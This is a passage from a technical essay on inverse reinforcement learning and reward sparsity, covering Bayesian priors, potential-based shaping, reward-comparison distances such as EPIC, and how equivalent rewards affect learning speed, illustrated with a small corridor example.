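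The answer changes again if we define the reward on state-action pairs. Komanduru and Honorio's program then returns −1 for choosing left in each state and 0 for choosing right, which is the left penalty from the first section. Ng and Russell's program, with λ just below its new critical value of 1, returns the same reward scaled to R_max.

| Program | Reward on states | Reward on state-action pairs |
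| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell, λ just below the critical value | −R_max for arriving in state 1 | −R_max for each left move |
| Komanduru and Honorio | −1.1 for arriving in state 1, −1 for state 2 | −1 for each left move |

As before, if someone swaps the corridor's controls, a reward attached to the buttons leads the agent away from the goal, while one attached to the states still leads it there. The demonstrations and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the predicted behavior depends on how the observer chose to write the reward.

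### The Laplace prior

Bayesian IRL replaces the penalty with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the observer's beliefs about the reward before seeing any behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different kinds of problem, including the Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the absolute value of the reward. If the entries of the reward vector are independent, the prior density of the whole vector falls exponentially with its L1 norm, so the logarithm of the density acts as an L1 penalty. They state that Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward under such a prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

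They use it because many real decision problems, they write, have "parsimonious reward structures, with most states having negligible rewards". They recommend a Laplace or a Gaussian prior for such problems. They also make rewards depend only on states, because observers usually have little information about the value of actions and might overfit.

The Laplace distribution doesn't describe this belief very well. With a rate of 1, the average entry has an absolute value of 1, fewer than 10% of entries are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, and the probability that an entry is exactly zero is 0. For planning problems with a few valuable goal states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution instead, with peaks at low and high rewards. But the density they print is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones.

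Exact zeros appear only if the observer reports the single most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior average because the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the behaviour, usually has several peaks. This average is normally nonzero everywhere, even with a Laplace prior.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward rather than the average. The average can fail to fit the behaviour because it includes rewards that don't fit it. They give an example with five states in a chain, where one action tends to move the agent right and the other returns it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. Even with a prior centred on these values, the average reward led to the wrong action at the left end, while the most probable reward led to the correct policy.

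### Odds that data cannot change

To update the prior, the observer needs the probability of the observed actions under each reward. Choi and Kim write it as

P(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b))

where β measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. Shaping lowers Q\* by the same amount for every action in a state, and this amount cancels in the fraction. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore give any set of demonstrations the same probability. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between them after seeing the data are equal to the odds before.

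We can calculate these odds for the corridor with rewards on moves and a Laplace prior of rate 1, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖R‖₁).

- The arrival reward has a norm of 1, and the version shaped with the distance potential has a norm of 6.1. The prior favours the arrival reward by exp(5.1), or about 164 to 1.
- The advantage form has a norm of 0.442. The prior favours it over the arrival reward by exp(0.558), or about 1.7 to 1.

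Even a million demonstrations would not change either figure, so an observer who reports 164 to 1 as a finding about the agent is reporting only the prior.

Data can change the odds between rewards that differ by more than shaping. The left penalty has a norm of 3, so the prior favours the arrival reward by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. But with β = 1, a straight walk from state 1 to G is about 2.5 times as probable under the left penalty, because its advantages are larger. After three such walks, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the left penalty.

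The odds that never change still depend on the units of the reward. If entering G is worth 10 instead of 1 and the prior stays the same, the odds in favour of the advantage form rise from 1.7 to about 265 to 1. Scaling causes another problem if the observer doesn't know β. Halving every reward and doubling β gives the same action probabilities and a higher prior density, so the most probable reward shrinks towards zero unless the observer also has a prior for β.

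The cancellation also requires the observer to normalise over the actions in each state, as Choi and Kim do. Ramachandran and Amir treat the normalising constant as the same for all rewards when they analyse their sampling algorithm. Taken literally, this would make a reward function more probable whenever a positive constant is added to the reward in every state, even in a task that never ends, where the constant has no effect on behaviour.

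### When sparsity is a reasonable assumption

A prior that demonstrations can't overturn may still be right. If a programmer trained the agent, someone wrote a particular reward function with a definite number of nonzero entries. Programmers often write "1 on reaching the goal" and rarely write out a table of advantages. An observer who knows this has good reason to prefer the arrival reward, even though both rewards produce the same behaviour.

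*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* claims more broadly that rewards are parsimonious in many applications. However, its priors favour rewards that rarely change over time or depend on few features, and neither property implies that most entries are zero.

A correct prior can help a lot. Choi and Kim tested several methods on grids whose reward weights they drew from a Gaussian distribution. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 weights, using that Gaussian as the prior instead of a uniform one reduced the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83. The learned policies were about equally good, with losses of 0.16 and 0.13. In the five larger problems, the correct prior also improved the policy. The same reasoning applies to a sparse prior if the true reward is sparse.

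A sparse reward that explains a policy can also be useful even if the agent wasn't trained on it. Someone who wants a single explanation may find "it gets 1 for reaching the goal" more useful than six decimal numbers. But the L1 norm is a poor guide for choosing such a reward, because it can favour the advantage form.

Behaviour can provide some evidence for a sparse reward. Suppose the log-odds of going right in states 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 81 : 171 : 190. In Choi and Kim's model, a single reward for entering G always produces this ratio, while a reward with randomly drawn entries almost never does. Finding this ratio, within the accuracy of the data, would therefore be a striking coincidence unless the reward had some simple structure. That structure need not be sparse, because the equivalent negative reward for each move produces the same ratio.

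Only evidence from outside the demonstrations can distinguish rewards that differ by shaping. The best evidence would be the training code or the designer's account. Without either, an observer could collect the reward functions that designers wrote for similar tasks and count their nonzero entries, using the same form and base value as in the inference. Observing how the agent learned could also help, because equivalent rewards can lead to different learning.

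It is harder to tell whether an animal's reward is sparse. Zhu and colleagues want their method to help psychologists and neuroscientists estimate the rewards behind animal and human behaviour, but nobody wrote those rewards down. To call a mouse's reward sparse, a researcher would first need to identify something in the mouse that corresponds to the reward vector, and then measure it.

An observer without such evidence can use a criterion that doesn't favour sparse rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) considers an observer choosing a policy for a new environment, where the rewards that fit the old behaviour may lead to different policies. It proposes an "average" of these policies and shows that the observer can obtain it by planning with the average reward from a bounded part of the set of fitting rewards. The choice of bounds is still an assumption, but the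 observer doesn't have to assume that most of the agent's rewards are zero.

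## Sparsity penalties that account for equivalent rewards

A sparsity penalty on the reward vector can prefer one of two rewards that no demonstration could tell apart. To avoid this, we can penalise the equivalence class instead. Under potential shaping, the penalty of a class is the smallest norm that any potential can produce:

P(R) = min_Φ ‖R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)‖

The norm covers all possible transitions and can be the L0 count or the L1 norm. Shaping R with another potential Ψ leaves P(R) unchanged. Shaping R with Ψ and then with Φ gives the same reward as shaping it once with Φ + Ψ, so searching from R or from its shaped version covers the same set of rewards.

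In the corridor, the step cost and the reward of 9 for entering G both have an L1 class penalty of 3.98, although their L1 norms are 6 and 9.

### Fixing the scale

Like the ordinary L1 penalty, the L1 class penalty doubles when the reward doubles, so we need another way to fix the scale. For example, we could rescale each reward so that either the smallest or the largest gap between right and left is 1.

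In the three-state corridor, the advantage form has the smallest L1 norm in its class whenever "always go right" is the only optimal policy. The L1 class penalty is then the sum of the gaps between right and left.

| Reward | L0 class penalty | L1 class penalty | L1, smallest gap set to 1 | L1, largest gap set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 1 | 0.442 | 5.46 | 2.33 |
| Step cost | 1 | 3.978 | 5.46 | 2.33 |
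| Progress | 3 | 1.022 | 3.77 | 2.22 |
| Left penalty | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first scaling rule selects the left penalty, and the second selects the progress reward. The arrival reward and the step cost tie in both columns, as equivalent rewards should. Neither rule selects them, even though their class has the smallest L0 count.

The L1 class penalty doesn't work with Ng and Russell's objective here, because their objective adds up the same gaps. Subtracting λ times the penalty leaves (1 − λ) times that sum. If λ is below 1, the penalty doesn't change which reward is selected, and if λ is above 1, the selected reward is zero everywhere.

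The L0 class penalty doesn't depend on scale, but it is very sensitive to noise. As shown earlier, almost every reward has the same smallest count, |S|(|A| − 1), so the L0 penalty can't rank rewards that contain estimation errors unless it ignores small deviations.

### Optimising the reward and the value function together

If the agent follows a maximum-entropy policy and the observer knows it exactly, only one shaping class fits. A class penalty then has no classes to choose between, but we can still look for the simplest member of the class. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent that acts for T steps and whose reward may change over time. With a separate value function ν_t for each step, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes

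r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')], with ν_T = 0

The method minimises a measure of complexity over r and ν together, subject to this equation, so every solution reproduces the policy exactly. Because ν can take any values before the final step, the search covers every reward in the class, including those shaped by a potential that changes over time.

The first measure is the number of times the reward changes. In an example from the paper, an agent explores, heads for water when it gets thirsty, and then goes home. Its reward changes twice, however many nonzero entries it has. Minimising a count is usually hard, but Shehab and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the exact minimum in polynomial time.

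The algorithm starts at the last step and looks for the longest final stretch that an unchanging reward can explain. It finds the start of this stretch by binary search, solving a system of linear equations at each attempt. It then fixes the value function at that point and does the same for the preceding stretch, until it reaches the first step.

This greedy approach works because a reward that explains a stretch also explains any shorter stretch within it. No other solution can start its final stretch earlier than the algorithm does. By induction, the same holds for each preceding stretch, back to the first step. Every solution therefore needs at least as many stretches as the algorithm uses.

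The argument also requires that fixing the value function at a boundary never makes the preceding stretch harder to explain. The paper's proof of this adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would itself make the reward change over time. The claim is still true, because if the value function at the boundary changes by d(s), we can add d to the value function at every step of the stretch. The reward at each step then changes by the same amount, d(s) − γE[d(s')], so the reward remains constant over time and the policy stays the same.

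The policy determines the smallest number of reward changes, but not always when they happen. Suppose the reward depends only on the state the agent acts from. At the last step before a change, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does, so its action there doesn't show whether the old or the new reward applies. Because the algorithm makes each stretch as long as possible, it can place the change one step too early.

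### How much data this takes

Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, 50 time steps and five changes at random times. Each state-action pair had a random reward. Each change added a random amount to every reward, up to a limit that varied from 0.1 to 0.4. The table gives averages over ten random reward functions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guessing.

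| Data | Changes found (true number: 5) | Adjusted Rand index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |

The method needs eight million trajectories for a grid of only 25 squares because it works with confidence limits. It estimates the policy from how often the agent takes each action, and accepts any reward that fits some policy within the limits. If 200,000 trajectories are spread evenly over the grid, each square has 8,000 observations at each time step. For an action with a probability of 0.2, the paper's formula then allows an error of about 0.14 in the logarithm of the probability, which is as large as many of the changes in reward. With eight million trajectories, the allowed error falls to about 0.02.

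The algorithm never found more changes than there were, so its count from limited data is best read as a lower bound. An observer with 200,000 trajectories would usually conclude that the agent's reward changed once.

### Few features instead of few changes

The second measure is the number of features needed to describe the reward at all time steps. This is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm stands in for the rank as the L1 norm does for the L0 count. The solution gives only the space that the features span, because many sets of features span the same space. They therefore had to align the result with the true features before comparing the two.

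They tested this version on a grid with two features, a home square and a water square, whose weights drifted at random. They learned the reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then computed the best policy for that reward in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares, where the agent stays put with probability 0.8 whatever action it takes. The scores below are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

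| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy from the open grid | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky grid. In the grid with barriers, both other IRL methods did worse than keeping the old policy.

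The choice of reward within the equivalence class matters here because these rewards are attached to state-action pairs, so rewards that are equivalent in the open grid may not be equivalent in the altered grids. The low-rank assumption happened to lead to a good choice, but the test favoured that assumption because the true reward had only two features. The fixed-reward method had the true features but couldn't represent weights that drift.

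### Canonical forms and distances

Another way to deal with equivalent rewards is to convert each one to a canonical form before comparing them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) does this to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent on either, since a trained agent's behavior can hide errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. An agent trained on it still goes to A, so the mistake stays hidden until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

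Their distance is called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Write m(s) for the average reward for leaving state s, over actions and next states drawn independently from fixed distributions, and M for the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Shaping changes m in a way that exactly cancels its effect on R. EPIC then compares two canonical forms by their correlation, which removes differences of scale, and converts the result to a distance between 0 and 1.

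The canonical form is usually dense because each entry includes averages over many others. For the corridor, we treat G as a state that the agent never leaves and average over uniformly drawn states and actions. Suppose the reward is 1 for any jump into G from another state, including jumps the agent cannot make. The canonical form is then 0.58 for entering G from state 3 and −0.19 for each of the other five moves. All six entries are nonzero, while the sparsest member of the class has only one nonzero entry.

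The number of nonzero entries in a canonical form is the same for every reward in the equivalence class, but it mostly reflects the rule that defines the form. EPIC's canonical form has no zeros for almost any reward. A rule that sets the reward of one chosen action in each state to zero guarantees |S| zeros, even if the original reward was pure noise.

For comparing rewards, the member with the smallest L2 norm is a better canonical form than the sparsest member because it is more stable. The sparsest member isn't always unique, and a tiny change in the reward can change which member is sparsest. Jenner and colleagues prove that the distance between the smallest-norm forms of two rewards is never larger than the distance between the original rewards.

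### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC also averages over impossible transitions. If the real move into G still earns 1 but the impossible jumps into G earn 0, the canonical form of the arrival reward changes to 0.85 for entering G and between −0.15 and 0.08 for the other moves. The EPIC distance between the two versions, measured over the six real moves, is about 0.10, although both versions give the same reward for each of those moves. Including impossible transitions can be useful because they may become possible in a new environment. But a learned reward may have arbitrary values there, because its training data contained no such transitions.

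*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaces most of these averages with averages over transitions that a model of the environment predicts. In two simulated physical environments, the resulting distance, DARD, predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did. DARD still includes some impossible transitions. For the corridor's move from 3 into G, one of its averages includes a jump from 2 straight to G. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD's transformation can also take a reward out of its shaping class. Their own form uses only possible transitions and always keeps the reward in its class.

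Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the case where the data contain few transitions. The "sparsity" in the name of their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance refers to this lack of samples, which they distinguish from sparse rewards. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400. They add further averages to the canonical form to reduce the errors that missing transitions cause. When they used the distance to classify agents by their inferred rewards, it grouped rewards from the same agent better than the earlier distances did.

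None of these distances measures how sparse a reward is, and each depends on a choice of which rewards count as equivalent. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of the EPIC type is sound, which means roughly that a small distance doesn't guarantee similar performance. For example, adding the same enormous term to a reward and its negative makes the two sums almost perfectly correlated. But if the term averages to zero over the outcomes of each action, it doesn't change which policies are best, so the two sums still have opposite best policies. Gleave and colleagues do prove a limit on the loss from using the wrong reward, but it is proportional to the size of the reward vector, which is enormous here. The problem arises because EPIC treats rewards as equivalent if they differ by shaping and scale, but not if they differ by S'-redistribution.

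### Designing a sparse reward on purpose

A reward designer who already knows the task can look for an equivalent reward that is sparse and also helps the agent learn. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called EXPRD. The method favors sparse rewards because they are easier to interpret, for example when the learner is a person playing an educational game or when someone has to check a reward for tampering.

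EXPRD starts from a reward that is nonzero only at goal states and solves the following problem:

- Maximise the informativeness of the new reward.
- Give rewards in at most B states besides the goals.
- In each state, make every nonoptimal action worse than the target policy's action by at least the smallest such gap under the original reward.
- Keep every entry between −R_max and R_max.

The third condition ensures that any policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one. The converse need not hold, so the new reward can belong to a different shaping class. EXPRD measures sparsity by counting the states with any nonzero reward, so a state counts once even if all of its actions have nonzero rewards.

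Informativeness measures how soon the agent can see that an action is bad. EXPRD compares the optimal action with another action by the rewards that follow each one over the current step and the next h steps, with the agent following the target policy after the first action. If the difference is smaller than the full long-run gap between the two actions, the shortfall counts against the reward function. Shaping with V\* has no shortfall at any horizon, but it normally gives nonzero rewards in most states.

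In the corridor, suppose only the immediate reward counts (h = 0). The arrival reward already separates right from left in state 3. In states 1 and 2 it is zero for both actions, which leaves shortfalls of 0.081 and 0.171. With a budget of one extra state, EXPRD would choose state 2, where a reward of −0.171 for going left removes the larger shortfall.

For a given set of states, finding the best reward is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. EXPRD chooses the states one at a time, always adding the one that improves the result most. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions, a slightly modified version achieves at least a problem-dependent fraction of the best possible result.

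One test of EXPRD used a 7 × 7 grid of four rooms, where the original reward had one nonzero entry out of 196. A handmade reward for five important states led the agent to a suboptimal policy. EXPRD corrected this while rewarding the same five states, and it did about as well with only three states that it selected itself. In a second task, set on a line, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with EXPRD's reward, which included a large bonus for picking up the key.

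The designer needs the optimal values of the original task to set up the constraints, so someone has to solve the task, at least approximately, before EXPRD can help anyone learn it. This is reasonable for a teacher but less so for someone who wants to solve a new task faster.

### Choosing a reward by its use

EXPRD chooses a reward for a specific purpose, and an observer can do the same with an inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this by measuring how much it matters when the results differ.

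They describe each use by a set of possible choices and a loss L(r,x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if r is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls short of the best possible. They then choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data. If that loss is still too large, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

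In Lazzati and Metelli's example, Alice has unknown values for three kinds of object on a road, and the observer wants to know how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An observer who picks an arbitrary reward that fits could be wrong by up to twice as much.

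When an observer has to report a reward rather than a policy, the best reward to report may not fit the data. Suppose the observer knows that an agent gets a reward of 1 either for reaching G or for reaching state 1, but doesn't know which. Reporting 0.5 for each minimises the largest possible distance from the truth, though this answer is certainly false and has twice as many nonzero entries as either candidate. Sparsity would affect the choice only if the loss included it, for instance because a person has to read the result.

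### Shape, shift and rescale

To test whether a penalty depends on how the reward is written, one can have the method choose between two candidate rewards, then transform one of them and check whether the choice changes. The transformation can be shaping with an arbitrary potential, adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number. For an IRL method, one has to transform the candidates rather than the simulated agent's reward, because shaping the agent's reward would leave its demonstrations unchanged and every method would pass.

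The ordinary L1 penalty fails because shaping can change which reward has the lower value. It is 1 for the arrival reward and 3 for the left penalty, but shaping the arrival reward with the distance potential raises its value to 6.1. Shaping doesn't change the L1 class penalty, which is 0.442 for the arrival reward and 3 for the left penalty. However, multiplying the arrival reward by 10 raises its L1 class penalty to 4.42, above the left penalty's 3, so this penalty also needs a rule for the scale. The L0 class penalty is 1 for the arrival reward and 3 for the left penalty in every case.

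Adding a constant to the reward is a fair test only if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as it does in a task that never ends. In the corridor, the constant can change the optimal policy, and a good method should then treat the two rewards differently.

Whether shaping the original reward affects EXPRD's result depends on how the designer specifies the goal states. EXPRD's constraints and its measure of informativeness use only the optimal policies and the gaps between actions, which shaping preserves. But if the designer identifies the goals as the states with nonzero rewards, shaping can turn every state into a goal, and the limit B no longer restricts anything. The designer can avoid this by keeping a separate list of goals.

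A penalty can pass the test and still not favour sparse rewards. Shaping and scaling don't change the L1 class penalty with the smallest gap set to 1, but it is lower for the left-penalty reward than for the arrival reward, even though the arrival reward has one nonzero entry and no potential can reduce the left-penalty reward below three.

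## Why equivalent rewards differ in how fast they are learned

Two rewards can give every action the same advantage and still differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Suppose an agent has to enter a ten-digit code and gets a reward of 1 after the last digit if the whole code is right. It may need up to ten billion attempts. Without discounting, V\* is 1 as long as every digit so far is right and 0 after a mistake, so shaping the reward with V\* gives −1 for the first wrong digit and 0 for everything else. With the shaped reward, each failed attempt rules out one digit at a known position, so an agent that remembers which digits it has ruled out fails at most 90 times. The original reward has one nonzero entry and the shaped one has 90, but they have the same optimal policy.

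This is a good argument for treating sparsity as a property of the reward as written, because an agent learns from the numbers it receives, and equivalent rewards can give it different numbers. But whoever wrote the shaped reward had to know the code.

### How a reward spreads backwards

Value iteration is a standard way to compute Q\* when the environment is known. It starts with a table of zeros, and each sweep replaces every entry with the reward for that move plus γ times the largest current value in the next state.

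*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) works out how long this takes when moves are deterministic and only the goal gives a reward, B. After k sweeps, the value of a state d steps from the goal is γ^(d−1)B if d ≤ k, and zero otherwise. The reward spreads back by one step per sweep, so an agent that starts D steps away needs D sweeps before its starting state has a nonzero value. In the corridor, the first sweep changes only the entry for right in state 3. The second reaches state 2, and the third reaches state 1.

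The table shows, for each reward, how many sweeps it takes until the action "right" has the highest value in every state. All four rewards are equivalent under shaping and scaling.

| Reward | Nonzero entries, 3 states | Sweeps, 3 states | Sweeps, n states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 1 | 3 | n |
| Step cost | 6 | 4 | n + 1 |
| Arrival shaped with −distance | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage form | 3 | 1 | 1 |

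With the advantage form, the greedy choice is optimal after one sweep for a corridor of any length. The step cost has six nonzero entries but takes one more sweep than the arrival reward, because the first sweep only sets every entry to −1. Nonzero rewards reduce the number of sweeps only if they differ between good and bad moves.

Zhai and colleagues also study rewards for subgoals that the agent can pass only once per episode. If every route to the goal passes the same subgoals in the same order, the number of sweeps drops from the full distance to the longest gap between subgoals. In their small maze example, it drops from 8 to 3, and the agent still takes the shortest path. If different routes pass different subgoals, the agent may take a longer route. The subgoal rewards then speed up learning by changing the task, which potential shaping never does.

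They illustrate the risk with the game Pacman, in which the agent has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning earns 10 and losing earns −10. After 1,000 episodes of training, the agent won 0.6% of games with no other rewards, 78.0% with an extra reward of 1 for each piece of food, and 2.5% when it also got 1 for every step it survived. After 2,500 episodes, the agent with this densest reward won 12.9% of games, compared with 96.0% for the agent without extra rewards. It did worse because the densest reward made it concentrate on dodging the ghost.

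### Shaping and initial values

Most learning agents don't know the environment and estimate Q\* from experience. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives r and lands in s' changes Q(s,a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaped reward and starts from some table Q₀(s,a). The other receives the original reward and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). The error of the learner with the shaped reward is

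r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max_{a'} [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

This equals the other learner's error. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount at every step, so they always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choices of a greedy agent, an ε-greedy agent (which acts at random with a small probability ε), or an agent that chooses actions with probabilities based on the differences between their Q-values. The two learners therefore behave identically throughout training.

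In the corridor, an agent with the advantage form and initial values of zero learns exactly like an agent with the arrival reward and initial values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3. The second agent learns just as fast even though its reward is sparse. The difference in speed therefore depends on both the reward and the learner. In the code example, an agent could learn just as fast with the sparse reward if its initial values already contained the code.

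The advantage form also loses its benefit if the initial values don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V\* to shape a goal reward on a 25 × 25 grid, then trained Q-learning agents on the shaped reward. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 quickly found good routes, but those whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

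The proposed explanation is based on the first update. If every Q-value starts at q, trying an action raises its Q-value when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. When q is 1, the first try of any action lowers its Q-value, so the agent has to try them all. When q is −1, trying even a bad action can raise its Q-value.

This can trap an agent in the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and q = −1, the threshold is −0.1, and bumping into the wall in state 1 has a shaped reward of −0.081. If a greedy agent bumps first, it raises its estimate for bumping, while its estimate for going right stays at −1. It then keeps bumping forever as its estimate for bumping climbs towards −0.81, even though its reward function ranks the two actions correctly.

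Müller and Kudenko address this problem by adding a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state, which adjusts the reward to the initial Q-values instead of the other way round. This helps when a neural network stores the Q-values, because its initial outputs are hard to set. However, it can produce a large bonus or penalty for ending the episode.

Wiewiora's result covers only shaping with a fixed potential, in Q-learning and related methods that update tables of values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Abhishek Gupta and colleagues that some forms of shaping speed up agents that learn a model of the environment.

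### Learning speed with one target policy

Many rewards with the same optimal policy are not shaped versions of each other, and their learning speeds also vary. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Henry Sowerby, Zhiyuan Zhou and Michael Littman generated about 10 million rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, giving each state a random value between −1 and 1. About 5,000 of these rewards, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. Sowerby et al. trained Q-learning agents on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The number of matches varied widely. Differences in L0 can't explain this, because a random value is almost never exactly zero, so all 5,000 rewards were equally dense.

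A measure called the subjective discount predicted learning speed better. It is the smallest discount factor from which the target policy stays optimal all the way up to the agent's actual discount factor. A low value means that even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly. The correlation was not perfect. Among rewards designed to have particular subjective discounts, those with an intermediate value were learned fastest.

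They also aimed for a large action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest gap was 0.0024 for a goal reward of 1 and 0.0485 for a penalty of 1 per step. Agents learned faster from the penalty. But the penalty is a shaped version of a goal reward of 20, which accounts for the twentyfold difference in the gap. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 wouldn't change the choices of an ε-greedy agent whose value estimates start at zero, so the larger gap can't fully explain the faster learning.

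Wiewiora's result implies that an agent with the step penalty and initial values of zero behaves exactly like an agent with a goal reward of 20 and initial values of 20. The second agent initially values every action as highly as reaching the goal and lowers an action's value after trying it, so it keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried yet.

This matters far more in environments where wrong moves undo a lot of progress. Sowerby and colleagues describe a 1993 paper in which Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons analyzed Q-learning with initial values of zero. The learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, while on the order of |A||S|² steps are enough under a step penalty. Wiewiora warns that shaping can also cause the slow learning if the potential is equivalent to initial values that are too low.

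Additional rewards along the chain helped only if their sizes were right. Sowerby and colleagues placed subgoals at every third state. Giving all subgoals the same reward made learning slower than having no subgoals, while rewards that rose towards the goal made it much faster. They also tried two reward functions that gave each state its own value, and the one with an action gap near zero did much worse.

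### Density and difficulty

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested whether their measure of density predicts difficulty. They took the grid with 101 possible moves, three of which lead into the goal, and removed up to four moves that gave no reward, which raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97. An agent that moved at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal in a smaller share of episodes as the density rose.

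This shows that density can be misleading when one compares environments. It doesn't show that equivalent rewards can differ in how fast they are learned, because the environment changed and the reward didn't. Density also rose only slightly, from about 0.030 to 0.031, and removing useful moves makes a goal harder to reach anyway.

Molinghen and Lenaerts's other experiment kept the environment fixed. A team of agents had to cross two laser beams to reach the exits, and an agent could block a beam of its own colour to let the others through. The original reward function did not reward crossing a beam. Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, using potential shaping to preserve the optimal policy, and then delayed this reward by zero to four steps. By their count, the density was the same for every delay. In 30 training runs per setting, the agents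 learned much faster with an immediate reward than with no shaping, and a shorter delay gave a better policy. The timing of the reward therefore affects learning even when the density and the optimal policy stay the same.

Malegaonkar and colleagues varied what the reward was for. In their MysteryPath task, an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. It can succeed only if it remembers which tiles were safe. They compared four rewards:

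- The sparse reward is 1 for success.
- The aligned reward adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- The distractor adds about 0.0008 for re-entering a tile the agent already knows.
- The penalty subtracts about 0.008 for each step off the path.

The distractor is as dense as the aligned reward but gives no useful information. By their calculation, collecting it at every step forever would be worth only about 0.16, so success remains the best outcome. They also think the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable, though an agent that hasn't found the path yet can't identify which steps to avoid. They don't claim that the aligned reward leaves the optimum unchanged.

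The table gives success rates, averaged over ten runs, for agents that used RetNet, a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. In the last column, the agents also received E3B, an exploration bonus for observations that are new within the episode.

| Reward | No bonus | With E3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Aligned | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Distractor | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.55 |

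Without a bonus, one dense reward did much better than the sparse reward, and another did worse. Under the penalty, the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. The bonus almost removed the differences between the sparse reward, the distractor and the penalty. As with initial values, a change in how the agent explores can matter more than a change in the reward's density. (The bonus is itself a dense reward, and it isn't a shaping term, so it has no guarantee of preserving the optimal policy.)

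### Structural and potential sparsity

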